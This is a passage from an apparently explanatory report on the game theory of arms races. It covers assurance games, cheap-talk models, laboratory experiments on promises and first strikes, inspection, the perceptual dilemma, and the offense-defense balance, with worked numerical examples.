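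Neither state can safely stay at zero, because one unit against none is enough for conquest. Both therefore build until neither could win by a breakout, in which one state adds a unit and the other doesn't. If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to win, the states stop at one unit each, because a breakout would then give only a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs twice as many, they stop at two units each, and if it needs 1.5 times as many, at three. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, they build up to 11 each. They never fight, as long as both keep to their equilibrium strategies.

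The build-up can still be dangerous. If one state fails to build when it should, there is some chance of war, and the chance is higher if this happens early in the race. In a second version, where a war's outcome is uncertain, the states may fight at the start because an even chance of winning is better for them than paying for the whole build-up. This is more likely if they badly want each other's territory or if weapons favour attack.

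Fearon's states arm because they would conquer a defenceless neighbour if they could. In this report's notation, T is above R when neither state has any arms, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. An assurance game assumes that R is above T. The model is therefore a strong argument for arming against a rival that wants territory, but a weak one for arming against a rival that is merely frightened. It also leaves out first-strike advantages and accidents, the two dangers that worried Schelling, so two states that have finished arming are safe by assumption.

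### A first-strike game in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang tested how people behave when they can build weapons and use them. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In most rounds, each student earned a few dollars from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" (called a token in the instructions) for AU$1. For AU$1.50, a student could also strike the other. A strike by the student with more rockets wiped out the other's past earnings and 90 percent of future ones. A strike with equal numbers ruined both students, and a strike with fewer ruined only the attacker.

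Striking never earned anyone anything, so players who cared only about money would buy no rockets and never strike. But in an earlier experiment by Abbink and de Haan, which had no arms race, up to 80 percent of participants struck out of fear.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45 percent) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden from the other player | 29 | 3 (10 percent) | AU$7.60 |
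| Visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70 percent) | AU$2.43 |
| Same head start, with a chance to trade | 26 | 7 (27 percent) | AU$3.27 |

In the basic game with visible rockets, a balance of power kept the peace. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket at every opportunity, and they never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. So arming in step was safe but expensive, at AU$12 per player, and falling behind was very dangerous.

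Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes, because a player could not know who was ahead. One player had a lead in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, but no one in those pairs struck. This fits poorly with the view that deterrence depends on showing one's strength. The players still spent about as much as they did when everyone could see the rockets.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that inequality can help peace, but their result needs one side to be overwhelmingly stronger. The head start of half a rocket is a fragile lead that the other player can overturn in one round. In the version with the head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, which takes two rounds to overturn. The numbers are small and the players chose the gaps themselves, but the results fit the idea that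 a secure lead is less dangerous than a narrow one.

In the version with trade, each pair could split AU$7 per round instead of keeping their lottery winnings, which were at most AU$3.40 each. If they could not agree on how to split it, they kept the winnings. A strike ended the trading. The chance to trade cut strikes sharply but did not reduce spending on rockets.

The experiment can't settle whether disarmament leads to war, because its rules already protect two players with no rockets. A strike between players with equal numbers of rockets would ruin both, even if that number is zero. Real unarmed states have no such protection. Some strikes in the experiment also weren't defensive. In the basic game, three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear. Abbink and colleagues suggest they may have acted out of spite.

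### When disarmament is more dangerous

*A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) responded to the interest in abolishing nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz had revived with two newspaper articles in 2007 and 2008. In a passage that First Things (2009) reprinted, Schelling imagined that after abolition the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice and have targets ready for attacks on one another's nuclear facilities. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that whoever got the first few weapons would use them to coerce the others or to stop them from catching up.

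The burglar problem would recur in a disarmed world, with states rebuilding weapons instead of people shooting. A state that would be happy to stay disarmed might rebuild because it feared that others were about to. The first few weapons would also matter far more than they would in a world with thousands of them.

Partial disarmament can cause a similar problem. In his earlier book, Schelling warned that the risk of surprise attack could reverse the usual answer on whether to limit missiles. Suppose an attacker can destroy 80 percent of the other side's missiles, and the victim needs at least ten surviving missiles to retaliate effectively. If each side has 100 missiles, 20 survive and deterrence holds. If each side has 20, only four survive, and striking first becomes attractive.

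Others think that the ability to rebuild could itself keep a disarmed world stable. A state would expect to gain little by breaking the agreement, because its rivals could soon match it. Ford (2010) traces this idea, known as "weaponless deterrence", to the start of the nuclear age and credits Jonathan Schell's book *The Abolition* with bringing it into modern debates. In work for Brookings (2012), Michael O'Hanlon argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how the major powers could rearm if someone broke it, though he did not oppose abolition itself.

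Schelling and the supporters of weaponless deterrence expect states to keep the ability to rebuild their weapons. They differ on whether a state could get a decisive lead. If rivals would notice within days that a state was rearming, and could catch up before its lead mattered, cheating would achieve little. If a state could rearm in secret for months, or bomb its rivals' factories before they had rebuilt any weapons, it would have a strong reason to move first.

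The running example shows how dangerous the unarmed outcome has to be before it is no longer worth having. Suppose fear of a breakout raises the chance of catastrophe when neither side arms, while everything else stays the same, including the 1 percent chance of catastrophe when only one side arms.

| Chance of catastrophe if neither side arms | R | T | P | S | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
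| 1 percent | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 2.5 percent | 7.5 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4 percent | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Both sides are better off armed |

Above 2 percent, the unarmed outcome is more dangerous than the armed one and is no longer an equilibrium, because a side gains by arming alone. Between 2 and 3 percent, both sides would still prefer the unarmed outcome because it saves them the cost of weapons. Above 3 percent, they do better by staying armed, and there is no better equilibrium.

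## Whether talk, gestures and inspection can move both sides

Two sides stuck in the armed equilibrium of an assurance game would both gain by disarming together, but no court enforces agreements between states. A promise to disarm is therefore what game theorists call cheap talk, because it binds no one and leaves the payoffs R, T, P and S unchanged. It can help only by raising each side's estimate of the chance that the other will refrain from arming, which has to reach 87.5 percent in the running example.

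### Aumann's argument about promises

Aumann used the running example in 1990 to argue that a promise of restraint gives the listener no information. A side does better if its rival refrains, whether it plans to arm (8 instead of 7) or to refrain (9 instead of 0). It would therefore promise restraint in either case, and its rival can't infer from the promise what it will do.

The argument requires T to be above P. If they were equal, a side that planned to arm would not care what its rival did and would have no reason to lie. If T were below P, that side would want its rival to arm too, and would gain by telling the truth.

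Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a message believable. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what it says. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In the running example, a promise to refrain is self-committing but not self-signaling, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is neither.

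Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument, but suspect that talk would still often lead the hunters to hunt the stag together. It is always an equilibrium for listeners to ignore every message, but people who share a language rarely do. They start from the literal meaning and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also point to price-fixing. Two firms that promise each other to cut output face Aumann's problem, because each gains from the other's cut whatever it does itself. Antitrust law still discourages such conversations, and experiments generally support the view that they help firms collude.

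Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions might matter. He found Aumann's argument compelling if speakers choose their action before their message, but was less sure about it if they promise first. A speaker who has not yet chosen an action, and expects the listener to believe the promise, does best by keeping it.

### Promises in the laboratory

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument on 160 people in Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and saw each other's answer, but they could then choose something else. The researchers compared a game in which T equals P with one in which T is larger. The second game has the same trust threshold as the running example.

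| | T equal to P | T above P |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (R, T, P, S) | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 1000, 900, 700, 0 |
| Both refrained, without messages | 2 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Both refrained, with messages | 70 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Both kept a mutual promise to refrain | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

Players made about the same number of promises in both games, but they kept far fewer in the one where T was above P. After a mutual promise in that game, each player refrained only about half the time, so distrust was justified. The most profitable plan was to promise restraint and then arm. Messages also raised the share of pairs in which only one player armed, from 27 to 47 percent.

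The gap between T and P is more likely to explain this than the slight difference in trust thresholds (80 and 87.5 percent), because people played the two games almost identically when they could not send messages.

In a third game, R was 1000, T was 700, P was 900 and S was 0. Players who meant to arm now had a reason to say so, and when both players promised to refrain, both kept their word in 18 of 25 cases. But about half of the messages announced arming, and most pairs ended up armed. Clark and colleagues think the payoff for mutual arming, 900, was too close to the 1000 for mutual restraint for people to risk refraining.

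The Barcelona students described earlier behaved very differently when they could send promises. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998), an earlier account of that experiment, describes three versions of the stag hunt, with trust thresholds from 67 to 87.5 percent. One player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the experimenters passed the slip to the other player, and both then chose. Senders promised restraint 95 percent of the time and kept 94 percent of those promises. Receivers responded to them with restraint just as often. In the version with the running example's payoffs, both players refrained in 86 percent of pairings, up from 17 percent without messages.

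Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion by having some senders choose their action before they wrote the message, and the receivers knew the order. Most senders still promised restraint, but only 46 percent of those promises led to mutual restraint, compared with 90 percent when the message came first. In principle the order should not matter, because the receiver cannot see the action either way. In one of the six groups that chose the action first, everyone always refrained, while in others restraint collapsed within a few rounds.

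Honesty alone can't explain the Barcelona results. When Charness changed the payoffs to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79 percent of senders still promised restraint, but players chose to arm 90 percent of the time.

It isn't clear why promises worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Charness suggests that a handwritten message may be more convincing than one on a screen, that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. Promises increased mutual restraint in both places, contrary to Aumann's argument. The experiment on timing may be more relevant to governments, because a government that hears a rival promise not to arm often has to wonder whether a secret weapons programme is already under way.

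### Why a peaceful government might say "Hawk"

Unlike the players in these experiments, governments may not know each other's payoffs. In Baliga and Sjöström's games, that ignorance alone can cause everyone to arm, but cheap talk can prevent most of this arming if dominant-strategy hawks are rare.

Governments cannot avoid arming simply by having those with low costs of arming say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove". A government that admitted to being a hawk would prompt its rival to arm, so hawks would claim to be doves. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides still arm under any such scheme.

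In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments send the same message. In the earlier example, costs range from 0 to 9, the gain from arming alone is 0.1, one government in 90 is a hawk, and every government arms when there is no talk. Solving the equations for this example gives three groups of governments.

| Group | Cost of arming | Share of governments | Message |
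|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (including all hawks) | Below 1.79 | 20 percent | "Dove" |
| Fairly tough | 1.79 to 2.17 | 4 percent | "Hawk" |
| Peaceable | Above 2.17 | 76 percent | "Dove" |

If both governments say "Hawk", neither arms, because each has shown that it is not a dominant-strategy hawk and will match the other's choice. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", peaceful governments don't arm but very tough ones do.

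Each group does best with its own message:

- Very tough governments intend to arm and want an unarmed rival. Their rival refrains 76 percent of the time if they say "Dove" and only 4 percent of the time if they say "Hawk".
- Peaceable governments mainly want to avoid an arms race. One with a cost of 5 loses 2.2 points on average by saying "Dove" and 4.8 by saying "Hawk".
- Fairly tough governments care most about knowing what the rival will do, and after they say "Hawk" they always know. One with a cost of 2 loses 1.91 points on average. It would lose 1.92 by saying "Dove" and then arming, and 2.07 by saying "Dove" and then refraining if the rival also said "Dove".

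The talk works because the fairly tough governments do not say "Dove", which leaves a gap in the range of costs through which fear had spread. A government that hears "Dove" is now 79.3 percent sure that its rival is peaceable. The peaceable government with the lowest cost of arming needs to be 79.1 percent sure before it will refrain from arming, so it refrains, and so do all those with higher costs.

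With talk, both sides refrain in 58 percent of pairings, whereas without it they never did. In another 30 percent, a very tough government arms against a peaceable one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström show that some such betrayal is unavoidable, because a hawk will never reveal that it is one. If the gain from arming alone falls to 0.01, both sides refrain about 82 percent of the time. If it rises to 1, which makes one government in nine a hawk, the equations have no solution and the scheme fails. It is an open question whether a mediator could help at that point.

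Talk makes peace possible here but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides could still ignore all messages and arm. In a second equilibrium with informative talk, both refrain from arming only about half the time.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of the three strategies. They describe Hitler as an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. They count Ronald Reagan as a hawk because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. Reagan's case fits the model loosely, since a government that says "Hawk" in the model gets peace only if its rival says "Hawk" too.

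### Doubt that talk may not remove

Acharya and Ramsay get much bleaker results for their own game, in which states are unsure whether technology favours attack or defence. Both states arm whatever reading they get. They still do so if one state can send a message, however accurate the readings and however many messages it can choose from, as long as the number is finite. If both can send messages but each has only two to choose from, they still arm whenever the trust threshold is above 87.5 percent. The proof doesn't cover the running example, whose threshold is exactly 87.5 percent, though Acharya and Ramsay say the true limit may be lower.

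The reasoning is easiest to follow in a version where readings are whole numbers. Suppose talk persuades some states to refrain, and consider a state with the lowest reading at which either one does. Its rival's reading may be one step lower, and then the rival will certainly arm. But the rival still wants the state to refrain, so it sends whatever message would persuade it to. Since the state would hear the same reassuring message from rivals it fears and from trustworthy ones, it remains too doubtful to refrain. In this version, no exchange of messages helps, however elaborate.

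The two models differ in what each side is uncertain about. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, each government is uncertain about the other's private costs, which are unrelated to its own. Governments with different costs put different weights on keeping the rival unarmed and on knowing what it will do, so some willingly say "Hawk". In Acharya and Ramsay's game, the states are uncertain about a fact that matters to both, and differences in what they know about it don't produce the same variety of motives. Leaders may therefore learn something from talking when they are unsure what the other wants, but may not when both are unsure what a new weapon can do.

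Closely related beliefs do not always stop talk from working. Acharya and Ramsay mention an example by Baliga and Stephen Morris in which it works even though the players' private information is correlated. Acharya and Ramsay also leave open whether richer two-way talk could succeed in the main versions of their own game. Their negative results, like Aumann's argument, assume that T is above P. They show that talk can sometimes restore restraint when T is not above P.

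### The outside provocateur

Talk can also make fear worse. In Baliga and Sjöström's later paper, the two leaders say nothing, but an extremist in the first country can make a public provocation before they choose whether to arm. The extremist wants the first leader to arm, and knows that leader's cost of arming. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, and a provocation changes nobody's payoffs. They give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped to spark the Second Intifada.

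In the earlier example, costs range from 0 to 12 and governments arm if their cost is below 4. If there is an extremist, a provocation makes the second leader arm unless that leader is a dove. The first leader expects this and arms at any cost below 8.5.

A provocation also hurts the extremist by making the second country more likely to arm, so the extremist provokes only when doing so will change the first leader's mind. In this example, that happens when the first leader's cost of arming is between about 6 and 8.5. Silence is therefore alarming too, because it may mean that the first leader plans to arm anyway. The chance of this is 63 percent, compared with 33 percent if there were no extremist. Baliga and Sjöström compare the silence to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does not bark at an intruder because it knows him.

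| | No extremist | With an extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 44 percent | 13 percent |
| One arms | 44 percent | 42 percent |
| Both arm | 11 percent | 45 percent |

Both leaders would be better off if both ignored the extremist, but neither can safely do so alone because each expects the other to react. Baliga and Sjöström say nobody knows to what extent the leaders could defeat a provocation by talking to each other.

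### Gestures that cost something

A hawk can make the same promises as a peaceful side without giving anything up, so a peaceful side may need to do something that a hawk would not. Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops this idea. As Acharya and Ramsay summarise it, trustworthy states can often distinguish themselves from untrustworthy ones, and gestures that require a sacrifice can reduce distrust to a manageable level even when it starts very high.

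The running example can show when a gesture distinguishes a trustworthy side from a hawk. Suppose the second side is trustworthy, and the first side knows it. The second side thinks the first is equally likely to be trustworthy or a hawk, so it will arm unless something reassures it. A hawk has the same payoffs as a trustworthy side, except that it gets 10 by arming alone.

If a gesture persuades the second side to refrain, a trustworthy first side moves from mutual arming to mutual restraint and gains R − P, or 2 points. A hawk moves from mutual arming to arming alone and gains T − P, or 3 points. The gesture distinguishes a trustworthy side from a hawk if the trustworthy side loses less than 2 points by making it and the hawk loses more than 3.

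A gesture that lowers a hawk's payoff as much as a trustworthy side's, such as a payment, can't distinguish the two. Any hawk with the same R and P would gain more from a successful deception than a trustworthy side would from peace, so it would accept at least as large a loss. The gesture has to hurt hawks more. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack might lower a trustworthy side's payoff by 1 point and a hawk's by 4.

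The gesture can work even if some hawks make it too. If trustworthy sides always make it and one hawk in seven imitates them, the second side's confidence rises from 50 to 87.5 percent, which is just enough. In this example the gesture changes only that belief. In practice it may also lower S for the side that makes it, since a government that scraps its weapons is more exposed if it has misjudged its rival.

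A state can make a gesture by not arming at first. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) describes how this works in Kydd's three-period 1997 model, where a state's early decision to arm or refrain shows others whether it is likely to attack later. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would also often work in situations like the one they model, but they did not study them.

### Inspection

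Inspection can help even if neither side learns anything about the other's motives, because it changes T and S. A side that arms in secret keeps its lead until the other notices and catches up. Suppose inspection lets the other side catch up halfway through the period that the payoffs cover. Each side then gets the lopsided payoff for half the period and P for the rest, so T falls from 8 to 7.5 and S rises from 0 to 3.5. This lowers the trust threshold from 87.5 to 70 percent. If the other side catches up after a tenth of the period, the threshold falls to 27 percent.

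Openness may not always be good for peace. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that may or may not have succeeded in building weapons of mass destruction, and a major power that is deciding whether to attack it. A fearful major power wants to attack if the small country is armed, to remove the threat, while a greedy one wants to attack if it is unarmed, to take its resources. The small country doesn't know which kind it faces.

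Suppose a country has a weapons programme with an even chance of success. A greedy power will attack if it thinks the country is less than 40 percent likely to be armed, and a fearful power will attack if it thinks the country is more than 60 percent likely to be armed. If the country never reveals whether the programme succeeded, it is safe from both. If inspectors publish the truth, the fearful power attacks when the programme has succeeded and the greedy power attacks when it has failed. The country may then build a larger programme if it thinks a greedy attacker is more likely than a fearful one.

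Baliga and Sjöström have in mind Saddam Hussein, who had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period. Their result depends on real doubt about whether the major power is fearful or greedy. An unarmed country that knew its rival was only afraid would invite the inspectors in. The model is therefore a weaker objection to inspection between two sides in an assurance game, where neither would gain by attacking or arming against a rival it knew to be harmless.

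More accurate information can fail to help for another reason. Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen model a state that makes a demand on another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. War never occurs in their model when the first state has perfect information, but partly improving its information can make war more likely. The danger may therefore not fall steadily as inspection improves.

### Fear of starting a race

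Rivals who face each other year after year have a further reason not to arm, because arming today may set off a race that neither wants. Balsgaard models this fear by repeating Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely. In the peaceful equilibrium, each state refrains from arming until the other arms, then arms in response.

The threat can restrain even the hawk from the previous example, which gets 10 by arming alone. Suppose its rival refrains until the hawk arms, then arms forever. By arming, the hawk would gain 1 point in the first year but lose 2 in every later year, when it would get 7 instead of 9. If it values each year's payoff 90 percent as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 18 points, so it refrains. Repetition in effect lowers T, because the payoff from arming alone now includes the race that follows.

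The threat is weaker against a hawk that thinks its rival might be a pacifist, Balsgaard's word for a dominant-strategy dove. A hawk that arms against a pacifist gets 10 every year. With the same numbers, it refrains from arming only if it thinks the chance that its rival is a pacifist is below about 63 percent. Balsgaard also finds that a larger share of pacifist states makes cooperation less likely, and warns governments not to rule out nuclear weapons unconditionally. In the one-shot game, pacifist states made cooperation more likely because they stopped fear from spreading. Which effect is larger in practice depends on whether the main danger is frightened governments or opportunistic ones.

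Balsgaard suggests that fear of starting an arms race is one reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons since the Second World War. The small number also fits other explanations, such as the threat of a preventive attack on any country that tries.

Repeated play does more to keep two sides unarmed than to disarm them. The threat of arming in response deters a side only if its rival would notice it arming, so secret programmes weaken the threat. Once both are armed, neither has anything left to threaten the other with, because arming every year whatever the other side does is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

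## Whether real arms races have two equilibria

A real arms race has an unarmed equilibrium only if each side prefers mutual restraint to arming alone (R > T). If even one side would rather arm alone, restraint can last only if something else, such as the threat of a later race, deters that side. Whether the model fits therefore depends on a preference that is hard to observe, because governments rarely get the chance to act on it and often have reason to misstate it.

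### What a state's behaviour reveals

We can infer very little about which game two states are in from the fact that they are armed, because in both the assurance game and the Prisoner's Dilemma a state will arm if it expects its rival to. A state's choice is more informative when the state is confident that its rival is unarmed and will stay that way. If it still arms, it probably prefers T to R.

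Such cases are hard to find. The United States went on building atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union had none, which looks like a preference for arming alone. But American leaders expected a Soviet bomb sooner or later, so they may have been preparing for a world in which both sides were armed.

The hydrogen bomb is just as ambiguous. According to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, American leaders believed that if the Soviets got it first, they would test it and try to profit from it, and he thinks this belief was probably right. In his view, both sides were tempted to get ahead as well as afraid of falling behind, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the American debate that Jervis describes would also make sense in an assurance game. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union lead for a while, and supporters thought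 a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. They disagreed about S, and a government that thinks S is terrible may build a weapon without wanting to be the only one that has it.

Historians sometimes look for missed opportunities instead. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a case where the parties preferred, or would have preferred, at least one alternative to having no agreement. Finding such a case would not show which game the parties were in, because both sides prefer mutual restraint (R) to mutual arming (P) in a Prisoner's Dilemma too.

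### The perceptual dilemma

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous tried to measure the preferences themselves. He surveyed the United States Senate and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw different payoffs, unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that neither side saw them correctly. He called this a perceptual dilemma.

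Plous (1993) gives the full definition in *The Nuclear Arms Race*. Each side likes mutual arms reductions (R) best and disarming while the other arms (S) least, but believes the other would most like to arm alone (T).

If that is right, the superpowers were in an assurance game, where mutual restraint was an equilibrium. But each side thought its rival was a hawk, and in the game it believed it was playing, only mutual arming was an equilibrium. A side would not need to be certain that its rival was a hawk to choose arming. With the payoffs of the running example, it arms as soon as it thinks the chance of facing a hawk is above 12.5 percent.

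Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish between uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. Plous's dilemma is closest to the first, except that his two sides hold mistaken beliefs about each other rather than uncertain ones. Better monitoring of weapons would not necessarily correct those beliefs, because a rival may build the same missiles out of fear or greed.

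The evidence for the dilemma is only suggestive. A senator can say that America would like mutual disarmament best without committing to it, and a hawk would have reason to say the same. The Soviet stand-ins did not make Soviet policy. Most people also like to think of their own country as peaceful, so both sides could have given these answers even if neither was as peaceful as it believed.

For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, and he counts their answers as support for the perceptual dilemma. Outsiders have less reason to flatter either superpower, but they know its reputation better than its private preferences. But respondents in another survey, of Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, more often saw the relationship as a Prisoner's Dilemma.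 Plous accepts that Soviet and American preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, and makes his claim about what the arms race had become more recently.

The distinction matters for what a government should try. Plous (1987) tested two strategies in laboratory versions of the perceptual dilemma and the Prisoner's Dilemma. One strategy matched what the other player did throughout, and the other began with a period of unconditional cooperation before matching. Matching alone kept the players competing in both games. Starting with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation from players in the perceptual dilemma than from players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment shows that starting with cooperation can work on people who have the preferences and beliefs of a perceptual dilemma, but not that the superpowers had them.

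Plous recommends a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. A time limit can make a first move a much better bet. Suppose the running example's payoffs are yearly, and a side values each year's payoff 90 percent as much as the one before. The side disarms alone for one year, then rearms if its rival has not followed. It loses 7 points that year. If the rival follows, the side gains 2 points in every later year, which is worth 18 points today. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the rival's chance of following is above 7/18, or about 39 percent. A side that chooses only once needs that chance to be above 87.5 percent. This assumes that the side survives the year it is disarmed alone and that its rival can't turn that year into a permanent advantage.

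### What attack and defence do to the payoffs

States' preferences are very hard to measure directly, so it may be easier to ask when the conditions of a race would give them the preferences of an assurance game. Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual cooperation (higher R), smaller losses from being exploited (higher S), smaller gains from exploiting the other side (lower T), and heavier losses when both defect (lower P). Each change also lowers the trust threshold.

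He then says the two conditions that matter most are whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell the weapons apart** | Most dangerous: S is very low, and any attempt at protection looks like a threat | Milder dilemma: S is higher, but protection still alarms others |
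| **States can tell the weapons apart** | A state can protect itself without alarming others, but defence is expensive and aggression may pay | Safest: protection is cheap and alarms nobody |

The balance between attack and defence mainly affects S, because an unarmed state loses more if conquest is easy. Easy conquest can also raise T. It is worth more to a state that wants territory, and a state that wants only safety may see expansion as the only way to be safe.

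Being able to tell defenses from offensive weapons adds a third choice. Suppose a side can build fortifications that threaten nobody and fully protect it from an armed rival. In the running example, building them gets a side 9 points minus their cost, while arming against an armed rival gets it 7. If the fortifications cost less than 2 points, they are the better reply to an armed rival, and the armed equilibrium disappears. If attack has such an advantage that they cost more than 2 points, the armed equilibrium survives. If neither side can tell fortifications from weapons, both may keep paying for fortifications because each thinks the other is armed.

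The balance also affects how far a race goes. Jervis asks whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough and one state adds $100 of arms, the other adds $50, the first responds with $25, and so on until the first has added about $133 and the second about $67. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the last, and only a lack of money stops the race.

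Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter more than the actual balance. Before the First World War, most of them thought that attack had the advantage and that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made attack impractical, so each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. The same governments were therefore in a much more dangerous game on land than at sea, partly because they overestimated the advantage of attacking on land.

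### States that want more than safety

A common objection to the assurance game is that some states are greedy and would arm even if they had nothing to fear. Some plainly are, and a game between two greedy states, or between a greedy state and a frightened neighbour, does not have the two equilibria. But the objection is hard to apply because greedy states are hard to recognise, for several reasons that Jervis gives.

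Geography can make a contented state behave like a greedy one. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor after his intentions became clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could protect itself only by threatening or harming others. A government's idea of security can have the same effect. In 1930 a French spokesman said that security included a nation's economic interests and the world's respect for it, as well as its territory. A state that defines security so broadly may prefer T to R while sincerely believing that it only wants to be safe. Jervis also thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, since German leaders saw war as the best way to do both.

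James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) raises a different difficulty. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and peace may require each to keep enough weapons to make an attack unprofitable. Each can know exactly what the other wants and still have to pay for deterrence every year. As in Fearon's earlier model of accumulating arms, a defenceless neighbour is worth conquering, so reassurance alone can't bring both sides' arms down to zero. Reassurance could still help two states that have armed beyond what deterrence requires. A change that favours defence would help in either case, because each state would need fewer weapons to deter an attack.

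In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model. They find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace then requires little spending on arms. As attack becomes easier, states become worse off because deterrence takes more weapons. But once war is the likely outcome, making attack still easier can leave states better off on average, because wars become shorter and states spend less on arms for them. States are worst off in between, where deterrence is expensive and any war is long and destructive.

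The simplest version of their model shows how a war could be worth more than peace. Suppose each state has 1 unit of resources a year and values each year 90 percent as much as the one before. The two share disputed interests worth 0.2 a year. The winner of a war takes all of these and gains 0.5 a year from ruling the loser's territory. It pays war costs of 0.1 a year but no longer needs weapons. The loser gets nothing afterward. If peace requires each state to spend 10 percent of its resources on arms, peace is worth 10 to each and a war with even odds is worth 8.15. If peace requires 40 percent, peace is worth 7 and war 7.85. War is worth more than peace once the arms burden passes about 31 percent.

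Bressler and colleagues point to the end of Japan's warring states period around 1600, when new technology and military organisation let three leaders unify the country after more than a century of civil war. They also caution that governments have often overestimated how easy attack would be, and that many wars leaders expected to be quick became long wars of attrition, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. Their result is also an average taken before anyone knows who will win, and one of the two states does not survive. It describes a way for the rivalry to end without making the armed equilibrium safer, and that ending would be much less attractive if the war destroyed both sides.

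### What a two-by-two game leaves out

In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner made the broader criticism that the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are usually inadequate models of the international situations to which people apply them. How serious this is for the two-equilibrium account depends on which of the models' simplifications change the result, and two of them clearly can.

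The first assumption is that both sides choose at the same moment. But some states, like Jervis's well-fed hunter, can safely wait to see what the other does. Suppose the second side in the running example sees the first side's choice and can respond before any harm is done. The second side will match that choice, so the first gets 7 if it arms and 9 if it refrains. The first side therefore refrains, and neither needs to guess what the other will do. The armed equilibrium depends on arms being secret or responses being too slow.

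The second simplification is that a side either arms or doesn't. Real governments choose how much to arm. Suppose each side can choose any level from 0 to 1, where 1 is the armed choice in the running example. Weapons cost 1 point per unit, and the added chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, is the product of the two levels. The side with fewer weapons loses 9 points per unit of the gap. Each side then does best by matching its rival, so any level is an equilibrium if both sides choose it.

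| Level of arms on both sides | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 |
| 0 | 9 |

Two fully armed sides can now disarm a little at a time. Moving from 1 to 0.9 requires about 79 percent confidence that the other side will do the same, not much less than before. But if one side cuts by a tenth and its rival does not, the first side loses only 0.7 points, instead of the 7 it would have lost by disarming completely.

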